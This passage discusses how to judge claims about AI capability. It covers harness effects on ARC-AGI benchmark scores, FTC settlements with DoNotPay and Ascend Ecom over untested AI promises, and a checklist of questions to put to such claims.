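Low scores can mislead as much as high ones. In July, Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 could have been taken as proof that it couldn't learn a new game. OpenAI's researchers read its attempts and found two other causes. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and it also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI had an interest in explaining away the low score, but the large improvement after the harness changed supports its explanation.

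One good demonstration shows that a system can do something, but to show that it can't, testers have to try several reasonable harnesses, prompts and tools, and even then the conclusion applies only to that model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in a contest on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark, rose from 24.03% to 91.25% within a year.

Some criticism of Astra also went beyond the evidence. According to Live Science, independent researchers and the benchmark's creators warned that its record scores relied on "heavy prompt optimization rather than true general intelligence". ARC Prize's own account doesn't support this. Astra's two scores differed because of how much of its own reasoning it could keep, and OpenAI states that the settings weren't designed for this benchmark. Critics could still reasonably object to the mismatched comparison with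 Sol or the leap from games to economic work.

### Promises that reached the regulator

In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced several cases against companies that promised customers an AI professional or an AI-run business.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the product's legal work matched a human lawyer's and had employed no lawyers to check the quality of that work. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order forbids it to claim that its service performs like a professional unless it has evidence.

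Ascend Ecom offered to set up and run online shops for clients, and claimed that AI-powered tools would help them earn thousands of dollars a month. According to the FTC, clients paid tens of thousands of dollars each, the promised income almost never arrived, and the scheme took at least $25 million. In 2025 its operators agreed to a permanent ban on selling business opportunities.

Both cases ended in settlements, so no court weighed the evidence at trial. They also don't show that AI can't do legal work or manage a shop. The FTC's complaint against DoNotPay was that it hadn't tested its claim, and a company with a much better product would break the same rule if it made the same claim without testing it. In MerchantBench, even the best agents earned far less than three beginners, but those agents did make money, so a seller could truthfully claim a more modest income than thousands a month.

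### Questions to put to a claim

These questions apply equally to an advertisement, a research paper and a sceptic's essay:

- **What is supposed to be general?** The claim may concern the range of tasks, learning from little experience, transfer between fields or work across applications. Evidence for one doesn't establish another.
- **Can the system do it today?** If so, ask for the version and the date, and whether somebody outside the company can try it. If not, the claim is a forecast, and it should include a deadline and a result that would count as failure.
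- **What was around the model?** Find out which harness, tools and settings produced the score. If the comparison is with another model, check that it had the same ones.
- **What did people do?** Someone may have chosen the goal, written the rules, approved the payments or picked the best of ten attempts. Ask how many hours this took and what would have happened without it.
- **Which score is the lowest?** Then consider whether the job depends on that ability, and whether a person or another tool could supply it.
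- **What would have happened otherwise?** A useful comparison might be a person, a short script or last year's software. For advertising, it has to include people who didn't see the advertisement.
- **Who ran the test, and who gains from the answer?** An interested party can be right, but an independent repeat is worth much more than a second announcement from the same company.
- **What result would change the speaker's mind?** An enthusiast should be able to name a failure that would count against the system, and a sceptic a success that would count for it. It is best to get both answers in writing before the next model comes out.
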